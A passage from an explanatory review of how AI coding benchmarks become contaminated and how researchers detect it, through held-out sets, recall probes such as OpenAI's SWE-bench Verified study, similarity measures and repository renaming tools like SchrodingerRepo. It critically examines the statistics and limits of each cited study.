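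Testers should therefore apply the same date check to newly written tasks as to adapted ones, counting from the day the solutions became public. For DeepSWE, that was May 26, 2026. Its best published score rose from 70% in May to 79.0% in October. The newer models may simply be better, but testers can't rule out from the scores alone that some of them had seen the solutions.

### Cost, sample size and the authors' choices

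New tasks take a long time to write. At 40 hours each, FrontierCode's 150 tasks took at least 6,000 hours, about 15 times as long as the engineers spent reviewing SWE-Bench Pro. Toptal had 39 specialists working on tasks, but the final 100 came from only 17 of them. SWE-rebench releases a fresh batch of adapted tasks every few months, which would be hard to do with newly written ones.

The cost also keeps benchmarks small, which makes their scores less precise. When Vrdoljak and colleagues repeated the test on the same 100 tasks, the scores had margins of 0.4 to 1.9 points either way. The margins were 3.3 to 5.5 points when they estimated how much the scores might change with a different set of 100 similar tasks. Leaderboards that report only the first kind of margin make their rankings look more reliable than they are.

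DeepSWE's published margins are of this kind. Claude Fable 5, for example, scored 70% in June with a margin of 4 points. If a model always passed 70% of the tasks and always failed the rest, the choice of 113 tasks would add a margin of about 8 points. The real effect of task choice is somewhat smaller, because models pass some tasks only part of the time.

Private company code would avoid the problem of familiar repositories, but it is even harder to obtain in quantity. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents a benchmark built on code the company licensed from other businesses. Models are very unlikely to have trained on this code. But Real-SWE has only ten tasks, so each one is worth ten percentage points. The company recorded 640 runs with eight combinations of model and agent program, but repeating the same ten tasks doesn't show whether those tasks are typical.

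Adapted tasks are also more realistic, because somebody needed the original change and the maintainers accepted it. A benchmark author who invents a feature has to judge what a real team would want, and the project might have rejected the idea. FrontierCode reduces this risk by using maintainers, and Toptal by using engineers who know the project. Both still depend on the judgment of a few people, who decide what to ask for, how much to explain and which faults are unacceptable.

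The task writers also choose how hard the benchmark is. Toptal's engineers tried their tasks on Claude Opus 5 while building them, and the team selected the final 100 because they were difficult for current models. This leaves room for future models to score higher, but low scores are partly a result of the selection.

For this reason, a lower score on new tasks doesn't measure contamination in old ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 94.9% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, 73.8% on DeepSWE and 40.0% on ExpertCrowd-SWE. Memory may explain some of the difference between the first two scores, but DeepSWE's solutions are also several times longer. Results also differ widely between the two newer benchmarks. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored within 0.9 points of one another on DeepSWE, but up to 34.8 points apart on ExpertCrowd-SWE. Contamination probably doesn't explain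 most of that spread, because the two benchmarks use different scoring, agent programs and tasks.

### Held-out sets

The surest way to keep a new solution out of training data is not to publish it. Unlike a canary string, this doesn't depend on model developers' cooperation. Angulo and colleagues point out that a held-out set protects only the benchmark's own files. For newly written tasks, though, those files may contain the only copy of the solution. The 76 held-out tasks in ExpertCrowd-SWE are therefore better protected than the tasks in DeepSWE, which publishes its solutions, or the FrontierCode tasks that come from existing pull requests.

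Testing a commercial model still sends its developer the task descriptions and the model's solutions, some of which may be correct. The reference solutions and hidden tests stay with the tester.

The main drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't inspect the tasks. Kim, Zhang and colleagues, and Yao and colleagues could find faults in DeepSWE because Datacurve publishes its tasks, solutions and graders. Outsiders can't do the same with FrontierCode. Lu and colleagues report that its graders wrongly accept solutions 81% less often than those of SWE-Bench Pro, but elsewhere in the same announcement they say its graders make 81% fewer errors of all kinds than those of other leading benchmarks. Outsiders could check which claim is correct if they had the tasks. Cognition lets other model developers have their models tested, but they can't tell from a score whether the private grader was right.

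Publishing only 24 of the 100 ExpertCrowd-SWE tasks is a compromise. Outsiders can check those 24 and draw cautious conclusions about the rest, provided that the 24 are typical. If ten of the 100 tasks had faulty graders, a random selection of 24 would miss all ten only about 6% of the time. If only three were faulty, it would miss all three about 43% of the time. An audit of the public tasks would therefore probably reveal common faults but could easily miss rare ones, and it can't identify which of the held-out tasks are broken.

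The public part may also help test for contamination. Once its 24 tasks have entered training data, a model that has memorized them should do better on them than on the 76 it hasn't seen. But with so few tasks, the gap would have to exceed about 11 points before chance was an unlikely explanation, for a model whose results vary as much as Claude Opus 5.5's. The two parts may also differ in difficulty. Testers could correct for this by comparing the gap with an older model's, since that model can't have trained on either part, but they would still miss a small benefit from memorization.

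## Asking a model to recall the solution

A drop in scores on newer tasks can suggest that a model remembers some older solutions, but it doesn't show which ones. To check a particular task, an auditor can use a recall probe, withholding the repository and the fix and asking the model for details that aren't in the prompt. If the model has no search tool and supplies a detail it couldn't have worked out, it must have learned that detail in training.

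Asking a model to recall a fix is like asking it for a canary string, but code is easier to guess than a random string. A model that reads the issue about Astropy's QDP files can easily guess that the fix ignores capitalization, but knowing about the change to the "NO" check would suggest that it remembers the fix. If the auditor gave the model only the task's identifier, either detail would be strong evidence of memory.

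### OpenAI's probe of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI published the results of a large recall probe in which it used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's identifier, description and gold patch, along with the tests from the pull request.

GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw as much as it could out of the other model. It could change its question, the other model's standing instructions and the prefill, which is the start of an answer that the model has to continue. In two of the published examples, the prefill begins "Let me be precise about the wording", which probably makes the model less likely to reply that it doesn't know.

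After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the task the answer contained and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 used the earlier turns to adjust its approach. When an answer was rated "strong", another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. OpenAI's researchers then reviewed the examples they published.

OpenAI found that all three models could reproduce the fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. It published one example per model but no overall rate. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a similar test with human questioners, each model showed some recall on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled details of the patch or tests on more than 18%.

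### Gemini and the username pattern

The Gemini example is the most convincing of the three. It concerns the task django-11099, about the pattern that Django uses to check usernames:

`^[\w.@+-]+$`

The `^` marks the start of the username, the brackets list the permitted characters, and the `$` marks the end. But in Python, `$` also matches just before a final line break, so Django accepted "anna" followed by a line break. The gold patch replaces `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end. It makes this change twice, because Django has one validator for plain English characters and another for international ones.

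GPT-5 gave Gemini the task identifier django__django-11099 and asked for the exact task description and the complete gold patch. Gemini named the bug and the right file, wrote both corrected lines, and gave the correct line numbers for the two blocks of code that contain them. The identifier doesn't indicate that the task is about usernames, so Gemini can't have worked out these details from it.

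Another clue is that Gemini's version starts with `^`, which matches the code that Django merged and not the code in the issue. Grosse, who reported the bug in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, suggested a pattern that starts with `\A` and ends with `\Z`. The developer who wrote the fix first followed this suggestion, then went back to `^` after confirming that `^` and `\A` do the same thing here.

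Gemini was less accurate about the description, which GPT-5's prompt had required it to quote word for word. It got one sentence right, shortened the title and left out most of the explanation. It also wrote that the pattern should start with `^` and end with `\Z`, which Grosse never proposed. Gemini seems to have reconstructed the description partly from the fix.

The example doesn't show where Gemini learned the answer. Django's original pull request is also numbered 11099, so Gemini could have learned the answer from GitHub without seeing a copy of SWE-bench.

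### What the issues already gave away

The other two examples are weaker.

| Task and model | What GPT-5 revealed | What the model supplied | What the public issue contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| django-11099, Gemini 3 Flash | The identifier | Both corrected lines and their positions | Almost the same pattern |
| django-11451, GPT-5.2 | The identifier and most of the title | The two added lines, the file and the function | The same two lines |
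| astropy-13236, Claude Opus 4.5 | The identifier and the topic | A comment and the code below it | The same comment and code, with a proposal to remove the code |

In the GPT-5.2 example, the task is to stop Django from searching its database for a user when nobody has entered a username. As a hint, GPT-5 quoted the end of the title, "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". GPT-5.2 answered with a check that stops the function early if either the username or the password is missing. Stopping early is easy to guess from the hint because it's the obvious way to avoid a query. The hint doesn't mention the password, so the check for a missing password is better evidence that GPT-5.2 recalled the fix.

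OpenAI describes this answer as the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the two lines in the wrong place. Some sites identify users by something other than a username, such as an email address, and Django's function looks for this alternative first. The gold patch adds the check after that step, but GPT-5.2 added it before, so its version would reject a valid login from a program that supplies an email address instead of a username. The model seems to have recalled the text of the fix but not its position.

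Claude Opus 4.5 recited a two-line comment and the four lines of code below it. The fix deletes these lines, so every copy of Astropy from shortly before the fix contains them. They are also in the issue, which other websites have copied, as Lightrun's *Consider removing auto-transform of structured column into NdarrayMixin* shows. GPT-5 had already told Claude that the fix stops a certain automatic conversion. A model that knew the old code could find the relevant lines from that description without having seen the fix.

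During a normal test, the model sees the full issue. In the GPT-5.2 example, Augustin's *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None* includes the same two lines that Django later merged. Grosse's proposal for the username pattern would also work, and a copy of the benchmark on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face shows that SWE-bench uses the text of Grosse's report as the task description. A model can copy the answer from the prompt, so memory would add little on these tasks. The three examples show that the models had seen the material, but they are weak evidence of how much memory raised the scores.

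### Leading questions and lucky guesses

GPT-5 had the answers, so it could accidentally give hints. The second judge checked for these hints, but how much of a hint was too much was a judgment call. OpenAI manually checked only the examples in its post.

Repeated questioning also makes lucky guesses more likely. With 500 tasks, three models and 15 turns, the probe could produce 22,500 answers. If a model has an independent 5% chance of guessing a detail correctly on each turn, it has a 54% chance of getting it right at least once in 15 turns. Lucky guesses can't explain the Gemini example, which has too many correct details, but they could explain some of the less striking ones.

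OpenAI could measure how often the probe raises false alarms by running it on fixes that developers merged after the models' training cutoffs, since any "strong" rating on those tasks would be wrong. It did run the probe on SWE-Bench Pro and found far fewer and milder cases, with no complete gold patch. This suggests that the method doesn't find contamination everywhere, but SWE-Bench Pro's patches are also longer, which makes them harder to recite in full.

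### Naming the faulty file

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) used a simpler question that they could ask about every task. They gave a model the repository's name and the issue text, and asked which file needed to change. The model couldn't see the code or a list of files. They counted an answer as correct if it exactly matched the path of any file in the gold patch.

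A model may answer correctly because it knows the project or because the issue makes the file obvious, so a high score on SWE-bench Verified alone would prove little. Liang and colleagues therefore asked ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic the same question about other sets of tasks. They also calculated the results after excluding issues that contained file paths or import statements, which often name the file. The table shows the results for OpenAI's o3, which scored highest on SWE-bench Verified.

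| Source of the tasks | Tasks | Correct file | Correct file, without issues that contain paths or imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 76% | 70% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 200 | 69% | 63% |
| More recent issues from the same repositories | 217 | 59% | 50% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 245 | 55% | 47% |
| RefactorBench (reorganizing Python code) | 39 | 43% | 42% |
| Projects in C#, another programming language | 75 | 30% | 18% |

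Liang and colleagues give 53% as the highest score on the other popular Python projects, but their chart shows 55% for o3 and 56% for Claude 4 Opus. Either way, the gap of about 20 points from SWE-bench is too large to be chance. The other projects include NumPy, pandas and PyTorch, which are very likely in the models' training data. The researchers conclude that models know the SWE-bench repositories unusually well and have also memorized particular tasks.

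The evidence for the second conclusion is mixed. OpenAI removed vague issues when it made SWE-bench Verified, so the remaining issues should contain better clues about the file. This alone could explain why o3 did seven points better on them than on other SWE-bench tasks. The more recent issues are a better comparison, but Liang and colleagues only selected them to be newer than SWE-bench. They are not necessarily newer than each model's training cutoff, so some models may have seen those fixes as well. Projects also move and rename files, so a model may give a path that was correct in the version it was trained on.

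The comparison with other projects has a similar weakness. Many SWE-bench Verified tasks come from Django, which organizes its files by function and gives them predictable names. Finding the right file in PyTorch may be harder. Liang and colleagues compared the number of files in the SWE-bench, C# and RefactorBench repositories, but did not report file counts for the seven popular projects.

Knowing which file to change is also very different from knowing the fix. A model that has learned how Django is organized can often name the file that needs changing for a bug nobody has fixed yet. In a normal test, an agent can search the repository, so this knowledge mainly saves time.

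### Reproducing the missing code

Liang and colleagues came closer to testing memory of the fix in a second experiment. They deleted from the file every function that the gold patch changes, then gave the model the issue, the rest of the file and the names of the missing functions, and asked it to write those functions. The researchers split its code into overlapping sequences of five tokens (words, symbols or pieces of words) and counted how many also appeared in the corrected version.

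Claude 4 Opus had the highest overlap, with 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 28.7% on other SWE-bench tasks, 18.2% on more recent issues from the same repositories and 13.9% on the seven other projects.

A corrected function usually shares most of its code with the faulty one, so a high overlap could mean that the model remembers the old code. The researchers therefore also measured the overlap with the faulty version. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 4 Opus's code was 6.2 points closer to the corrected version. On the more recent issues, six of the eight models in this experiment produced code that was closer to the faulty version. Models that had learned the older fixes but not the newer ones would produce this result. It is better evidence than the file names, because knowing a project's structure wouldn't bring a model's code closer to one version of a function than the other. The differences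 are only a few points, though, and a model can also get closer to the corrected version by remembering the old function and fixing the bug described in the issue.

In a third experiment, Liang and colleagues gave the model only the code before each change in the gold patch and had it continue from there. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed block exactly in 31.6% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. These figures are hard to interpret because some blocks are very short, a patch with several blocks gives the model several chances, and the researchers didn't repeat the experiment on other tasks.

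*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) includes the missing comparison, for a different coding benchmark. The study gave Claude Fable 5 the first 40% of a changed block and asked for the rest. The model reproduced 15.1% of the benchmark's blocks almost word for word, which on its own would have looked like a leak of the benchmark. But it did the same for 14.5% of other changes made to the same repositories before its training cutoff. It had memorized parts of these projects, but there was no sign that it knew the benchmark's solutions better than the rest of the code.

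### Comparing passing solutions with the gold patch

An auditor can also look for signs of recall in the solutions that models submit during a normal test. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) did this in *SWE Atlas* for a Scale AI benchmark. The benchmark includes 70 refactoring tasks, in which an agent reorganizes code without changing what it does, and 90 tasks in which it writes tests. Experts wrote new instructions, but the refactoring solutions come from merged pull requests.

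For each solution that passed, the researchers compared the lines the agent added with those in the gold patch. They used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of lines that appear in both patches divided by the number that appear in either. A recited patch would score close to 1. If each patch adds 12 lines and 8 are the same, there are 16 distinct lines, so the similarity is 8 / 16 = 0.5.

On refactoring tasks, the average was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. On test-writing tasks, the averages for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 were between 0.08 and 0.11. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the agents wrote their solutions independently, but note that this doesn't rule out memorization.

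The refactoring figures are less reassuring than they look. As the example with 12 lines shows, two patches of equal length with a similarity of about 0.5 share about two thirds of their lines, and at 0.35 they share about half. The researchers took the figures to mean that the agents shared only a third to a half of their added lines with the gold patch. The paper also reports only averages, and an average of 0.51 could include some patches that match the gold patch almost perfectly.

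Even a perfect match might not mean the model recalled the solution. Refactoring often means moving existing code to another file, so two programmers working independently would add many of the same lines. In 64% of these tasks, the instructions also specify how other code should call the new version. Test writing leaves much more freedom, which may be the main reason its scores are lower.

Wu and colleagues rejected this kind of comparison when they designed BenchChecker, because a model can work out the developers' patch from the issue, or remember the idea behind the patch and write different code. Agents are more likely to end up with different code because they revise it many times before submitting it. Low similarity to the developers' patch therefore shows that the model didn't recite it, but the model may still have remembered how to solve the task.

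### Comparing answers from separate sessions

In *Cross-Context Verification*, Song (2026) tried to detect whether a model was recalling a solution by giving it the same task several times. Each attempt started in a new session, so the model couldn't see its earlier answers. Song assumes that a model will write the same solution every time if it remembers one, but that its solutions will vary if it works them out.

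Song tested Claude Opus 4.6 on nine tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with five sessions per task. Three were the tasks from OpenAI's examples, three had faulty tests, and three were controls with no known problem. In the sessions used for scoring, the model received only the issue. Song combined the results in a single number:

contamination score = 0.5 × similarity to the gold patch + 0.3 × (1 − diversity) + 0.2 × (1 − spread)

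Each quantity normally lies between 0 and 1. Diversity measures how much the five answers differ, and spread is the standard deviation of their similarity to the gold patch. Song treats a score of 0.6 or more as a sign of contamination. On django-11099, for example, the five answers were identical and had a similarity of 0.911 to the gold patch, so the score was 0.5 × 0.911 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.956.

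| Task | Similarity to the gold patch | Diversity | Score | Song's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| django-11451 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | Contaminated |
| django-11099 | 0.911 | 0.000 | 0.956 | Contaminated |
| astropy-7606 | 0.283 | 0.002 | 0.641 | Contaminated, with a faulty test |
| astropy-13236 | 0.297 | 0.451 | 0.509 | Genuine reasoning |
| The other five tasks | 0.093–0.414 | 0.557–0.714 | 0.368–0.529 | Genuine reasoning |

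The two highest scores are for the Django tasks whose issues contain the fix or something very close to it. A model that copied Augustin's two lines from the prompt would write them the same way five times, whether or not it had seen them before. These fixes are also very short, which leaves little room for variation. Song reduced variation further by running the model at temperature 0, which makes it choose the most likely next word almost every time.

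Song also treats the speed of the answers as a sign of memory. On the two Django tasks, the model began with the patch instead of an analysis and finished in about five seconds, compared with about 18 seconds for tasks classed as genuine reasoning. But an easy task would produce the same result. The patches fit Django's code even though the model wasn't shown the repository, which takes some knowledge of the files but not necessarily of the fix.

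Another weakness of the formula is that a model scores 0.5 if it writes the same wrong answer in every session, even if that answer doesn't resemble the gold patch. This helped push astropy-7606 over the threshold. The model's five answers to that task were nearly identical but unlike the gold patch, and none of the patches from a separate run could be applied to the code. Song suggests that the model had memorized a different solution, perhaps from an online discussion, but it may just have made the same mistake each time.

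Song reports a perfect separation between contaminated and uncontaminated tasks, with odds of 1 in 84 that it arose by chance. But the contaminated group consists of the tasks that scored at least 0.6, so the scores were bound to separate the groups. With the labels Song assigned before the experiment, the separation is not perfect, because astropy-13236, a suspected case, scored lower than two tasks that were not suspected.

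Song calls that earlier suspicion a false positive, but the results don't really conflict. OpenAI asked Claude Opus 4.5 to recite old code, while Song asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write a fix, and a model can have memorized the old code without having memorized the fix.

The method needs a control group of recent tasks that are just as short and whose issues also state the fix. If a model's answers are identical to the original fixes on those tasks too, the score is measuring how simple the tasks are rather than recall.

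### From recall to a scored run

A successful recall probe shows that a model can produce part of a solution when pressed for it. In a scored run, the model also sees the issue and the code, and may work out the fix from them instead of recalling it. Similarly, someone who has memorized the answer to 12 × 12 can still work it out, and the answer is the same either way.

The available evidence suggests that memorized code often doesn't lead to a pass. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, no model with at least ten memorized repositories did measurably better on those than on the others, although the study could have missed a small advantage. *E2E-SWE* (2026) had agents rebuild whole programs from a specification and compared their code with the public originals in sequences of 12 tokens. For three models, more than half of the sequences matched on 24 to 30 of the 186 tasks, but this much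 overlap was far from guaranteeing that the program worked.

A model that fails to recall a solution when asked may still have memorized it, just as a model that fails to reproduce a canary string may still have seen it in training. The model may recall the fix only after seeing the surrounding code. GPT-5.2 mentioned the `edit_only` parameter unprompted while working on the Django task.

*PatchBench* (2026) tested this difference with fixes for security flaws. It estimated that models shown only the faulty section of code had memorized 11% of the patches on average, and that agents working in the full repository had memorized 25%. A probe that withholds the repository could therefore miss more than half of the memorization that affects a real run. But the agents also had error reports and could test their patches. Better information brings a solution closer to the developers' own, so some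 of the increase may come from better work rather than memorization.

Auditors can instead search the record of a scored run for signs of recall. In *ReproBAIT* (2026), agents had to rebuild AI tools for biology, and a judge model checked whether the transcripts reproduced several non-obvious details of the original code. The judge ignored standard programming choices and anything in the papers and data that the agents had received. *ReproBAIT* warns that the judge can miss recall or report it where there was none, partly because the judge was much weaker than the agents it assessed. An agent can also use a remembered fix without writing anything that reveals it.

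## Changing the code to remove familiar cues

A recall probe can show that a model knows part of a fix, but not that it uses this knowledge in a scored run. Some researchers therefore change how the code looks without changing the bug or the rest of the program's behavior. An agent that works out the fix from the code should do about as well as before, but one that relies on remembering the project may no longer recognize it, so its pass rate should fall.

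In September 2026, Chen and colleagues published SchrodingerRepo, a tool that makes such changes to SWE-bench repositories. It can alter a repository differently for every run, so a developer gains little by training on any one version.

### Four ways to disguise a repository

SchrodingerRepo can reword the bug report, rename parts of the project, reorder its code and rewrite some of it. To reword the bug report, one language model paraphrases it, rearranges it and drops incidental details. Another model checks that the new version still contains every requirement.

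The tool renames the project's files, folders, classes, functions and other identifiers, but not names that belong to Python or outside libraries. Django, for example, has a class named `QuerySet`, which represents a collection of database records. The tool splits the name into `Query` and `Set`, replaces these with `Ledger` and `Suite`, and shows the agent `LedgerSuite`. It makes the same replacements throughout the project, so other names that contain `Query` now contain `Ledger`.

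The files on disk keep their original names. A translator between the agent and the repository puts the new names into everything the agent reads, then restores the original names in the agent's commands before running them.

The tool reorders code by shuffling the functions and classes within a file. Some definitions must come before others that depend on them, so it chooses a random order that respects these dependencies. An AI agent rewrites code by replacing the passage around the bug with different code that does the same thing.

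Chen and colleagues reorder only the files that the gold patch changes and rewrite only the code related to it, because altering whole repositories would take too many resources. These partial changes might help the agent a little, since the rewritten code could stand out from the code around it.

### Checking that the bug is still there

Before an agent starts on reordered or rewritten code, the researchers run the task's tests. All the pass-to-pass tests must still pass, which suggests that the changes broke nothing. The fail-to-pass tests must still fail, because otherwise the changes have fixed the bug by accident. For the Astropy bug, eight tests would have to pass and one would have to fail.

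Renaming doesn't alter the files, but the translator has to convert each command correctly. It keeps a list of the replacements it has shown the agent and reverses only those. For each kind of change, reviewers also compared 100 randomly chosen tasks with the originals, and an engineer checked the reworded issues.

These checks are thorough, but tests catch faults only in the behavior they cover. Rewritten code could contain a small new fault that the tests don't detect and a reviewer overlooks.

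### A recall test in stages

Chen and colleagues first measured how much the models had already learned about SWE-bench Verified. Experts divided each issue into pieces, from general to specific, and revealed them over several rounds. The model started with only the task's identifier and a few pieces. It never received the repository, the gold patch or the tests.

After each round, the experts looked for correct details that were not in the prompt. They distinguished three kinds of recall: the affected files or names, the logic of the fix, and the contents of the patch or tests.

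Every model recalled parts of the patch or tests on more than 18% of the tasks. This is more telling than the figure of over 65% for any recall, which includes tasks where a model named only the right file or function. Each round also gives the model more of the issue, which makes a correct guess easier. As with OpenAI's probe, running the test on bugs newer than the models would show how often it counts a good guess as recall.

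### How far the pass rates fell

The researchers then had four models attempt the original and altered tasks using the same simple agent program. Three models attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted only the 300 with the strongest signs of leakage.

| | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% | 56.7% |
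| Reworded issue | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% | Not tested |
| New names | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% | Not tested |
| Reordered code | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% | Not tested |
| Rewritten code | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% | Not tested |
| All four changes | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% | 42.3% |
| Total fall, in points | 8.4 | 11.2 | 6.0 | 14.4 |
| Average actions per task, original and fully altered | 20.5 and 33.1 | 11.3 and 19.8 | 46.2 and 99.8 | 51.0 and 92.4 |

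Renaming lowered pass rates the most. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, renaming alone lowered the pass rate as much as all four changes together. Rewording the issue made no difference to the two GPT models, so they don't seem to depend on its exact wording.

Gemini had the largest fall, but this doesn't show that changing the code hurts performance more on leaked tasks. Gemini lost about 25% of the tasks it had solved, and GPT-5.4-mini lost 24% on tasks that weren't selected as leaked. It would be better to compare Gemini's losses on these 300 tasks with its losses on the other 200.

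Chen and colleagues say they averaged each result over three differently altered versions. But all 15 pass rates for altered versions of the full benchmark correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 500, and an average of three runs would give a whole number only about a third of the time. The table may therefore show single runs. The effect of renaming is large enough to be credible even if it does, but the falls of one or two points from reordering or rewriting could be noise.

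The agents also did much more work in the altered repositories. For GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash, more than 80% of the additional actions were exploration, such as listing folders, searching, reading files and running small experiments. The amount of text they processed more than tripled.

In one Django task, the bug involved methods that Django creates automatically, with names like `get_FOO_display()`, where FOO is the name of a data field. These were replacing methods that users had written themselves. In the original repository, the agent searched the right folder for the method's name and found the code immediately. In the altered one, that folder had a different name and the method's name followed the pattern `render_%s_label`. The agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 but submitted the same patch. The limit was 250 actions, so a slightly longer search would have made it fail.

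### The control on newer tasks

If the new names make every task harder, pass rates should also fall on bugs that the model can't remember. Chen and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks from SWE-rebench, which collects recent fixes from GitHub, using only tasks newer than the model. The model solved 17.27% of them in the original repositories and the same share in the fully altered ones, so the researchers concluded that the changes don't make the tasks harder.

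The sample is too small to support that conclusion on its own. The pass rate corresponds to 19 solved tasks each time. On SWE-bench Verified, the changes reduced the number of tasks this model solved by 24%, and the same reduction here would be only four or five tasks.

It also matters whether the model solved the same 19 tasks both times, but Chen and colleagues give only the totals. If the tasks were the same, the result is fairly strong evidence, because a model with a 24% chance of losing each task would keep all 19 less than 1% of the time. But agents often get different results when they repeat a task, so the model could have lost six tasks and gained six others. With that much variation, chance could easily hide a real loss of four or five.

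The number of actions is better evidence because it is measured on all 110 tasks, not just the few that the model solved. The changes increased it by 8% on the newer tasks and by 76% on SWE-bench Verified. If the translated names were themselves a heavy burden, the increase should have been large on both. The difference suggests that the agent had an advantage in the SWE-bench repositories and that the changes removed much of it.

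That advantage could still have come from knowing the projects rather than remembering the fixes. The table shows the result to expect under each explanation when someone changes the names.

| Why the pass rate falls | Old bugs in familiar projects | New bugs in familiar projects | New bugs in unfamiliar projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model remembered the fix | Falls | Stays the same | Stays the same |
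| The model knew its way around the project | Falls | Falls | Stays the same |
| The new names are harder to work with | Falls | Falls | Falls |

SWE-bench Verified belongs in the first column. SWE-rebench draws on a much wider range of projects, most of them less famous than Django, so it belongs mainly in the last column. The control can therefore help rule out the new names as the problem, but it can't distinguish a model's memory of a fix from its knowledge of a project. The researchers would need recent bugs from Django, Astropy and the other SWE-bench projects to do that.

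### Other reasons for a lower score

Changes that preserve a program's behavior can make the program harder for anyone to understand. In *RepoMirage*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this deliberately by routing imports through chains of extra files, placing decoys next to the file that needed fixing, and moving constants into separate data files. The average pass rate of eight models on SWE-bench Verified fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the agents opened nearly three times as many files. Li and colleagues attribute this to weak reasoning across files, not to memory. The fall in pass rate is larger than any in Chen and colleagues' experiment, so the size of a fall is weak evidence of its cause.

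SchrodingerRepo doesn't add decoys, but its names may be less informative than the originals. Any programmer can tell from the name `QuerySet` that the class relates to database queries, while `LedgerSuite` suggests accounting. The renaming would therefore remove a useful clue even for a newcomer to Django.

The translation may also leave mismatches between the issue and the code. In the Django example, the agent looked for methods related to "display" and then had to confirm that the code for "labels" did the same job. If the issue still used "display" while the code used "labels", the tool caused part of the extra work, rather than a loss of familiarity.

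Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, found that names in code both carry information and prompt models to recall what they have memorized. Removing the meaningful names lowered GPT-4o's score for summarizing the classes in a program from 87.3 to 58.7. GPT-4o recognized a Minesweeper game in the original code, but without the names it only described the code line by line.

They also asked models to predict a program's output, which doesn't depend on the names in the code. On 96 solutions to contest problems, replacing the names with terms from unrelated fields such as medicine lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 82.9% to 72.1%, but DeepSeek V3's only from 99.3% to 98.6%. When the researchers gave the programs new inputs, GPT-4o answered with the output for the old input 13 times with the original names, which suggests that it had memorized those answers, but only twice with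 misleading names. Familiar names can help a model retrieve an answer, though these 13 cases explain only part of GPT-4o's success.

Old knowledge can also hinder a model. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) had models update a program to a new version of Pydantic, a popular Python library for checking data, without seeing the program's files. In 32 of 36 trials, the updated program passed the same 53 of 79 tests. After the researchers renamed everything in the library, seven models passed the same 24 tests in 66 of 70 trials. The models had evidently learned the same things about Pydantic and could no longer apply them after the renaming.

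In a related experiment, the researchers renamed only some of the library and told the models the new names. With 19 names changed, the models handled 18% of them correctly and mixed the old and new forms for another 39%. A model that knows a library well may fail on a renamed version because it keeps writing the old names. Knowing how to use Pydantic is ordinary programming knowledge, so such failures are not evidence of contamination.

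A remembered fix can also still work after renaming. The Astropy developers fixed the QDP bug partly with one of Python's own flags, which SchrodingerRepo doesn't rename. Django's username fix replaces `$` with `\Z`, which contains no names. A model that recognizes either bug from its description can still write the remembered fix. The drops of 6.0 to 14.4 points therefore don't set an upper or lower limit on how many passes came from memory.

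### Removing the documentation instead

For *Code-QA-Bench*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) took ten of the SWE-bench repositories and deleted all comments, documentation files and docstrings (descriptions that programmers write inside the code). They left the names in the code unchanged. Agents then answered questions about the code, such as where a program handles a certain request, instead of fixing bugs.

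Each model answered in three conditions: without the repository, with only the code, and with the code and its documentation. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 1 for accuracy, completeness and specificity. The table shows the results for 528 questions that should be answerable from the code alone.

| Model | No repository | Code only | Code and documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.560 | 0.891 | 0.918 |
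| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.442 | 0.892 | 0.899 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.514 | 0.873 | 0.882 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.482 | 0.772 | 0.755 |

The models' scores without access to a repository suggest that they know these projects well, but the scores don't measure memory alone. A model can earn points with a sensible guess, and the specificity score rewards naming particular files and functions. Asking the same questions about a project newer than the models would show how well a model can score by guessing.

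Documentation made little difference, partly because the researchers had removed anything from the reference answers that the code couldn't support. On another 100 questions that required documentation, it raised the average score from 0.860 to 0.931. But a model that has memorized Django's manual can still use it in the code-only condition, and the familiar names will help the model recall it. The researchers acknowledge that the names carry meaning and leave a test with meaningless names to future work.

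Chen and colleagues tested new names on 144 questions about three other repositories. With only the names changed, GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 70.4 to 66.4 out of 100. DeepSeek V4 Flash's score fell only from 73.0 to 72.5, but it took 41% more actions. Familiar names seem to help models understand code as well as repair it, although they seem to matter much less for a model that explores more.

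### Matched twins

Another way to remove familiarity is to test the model on different tasks of the same kind and difficulty. Braun proposes that benchmark makers set aside a random part of the tasks from the start and release it separately or only on request. Because the split is random, neither part should be systematically harder, so a model that does clearly better on the public part has probably benefited from its publication.

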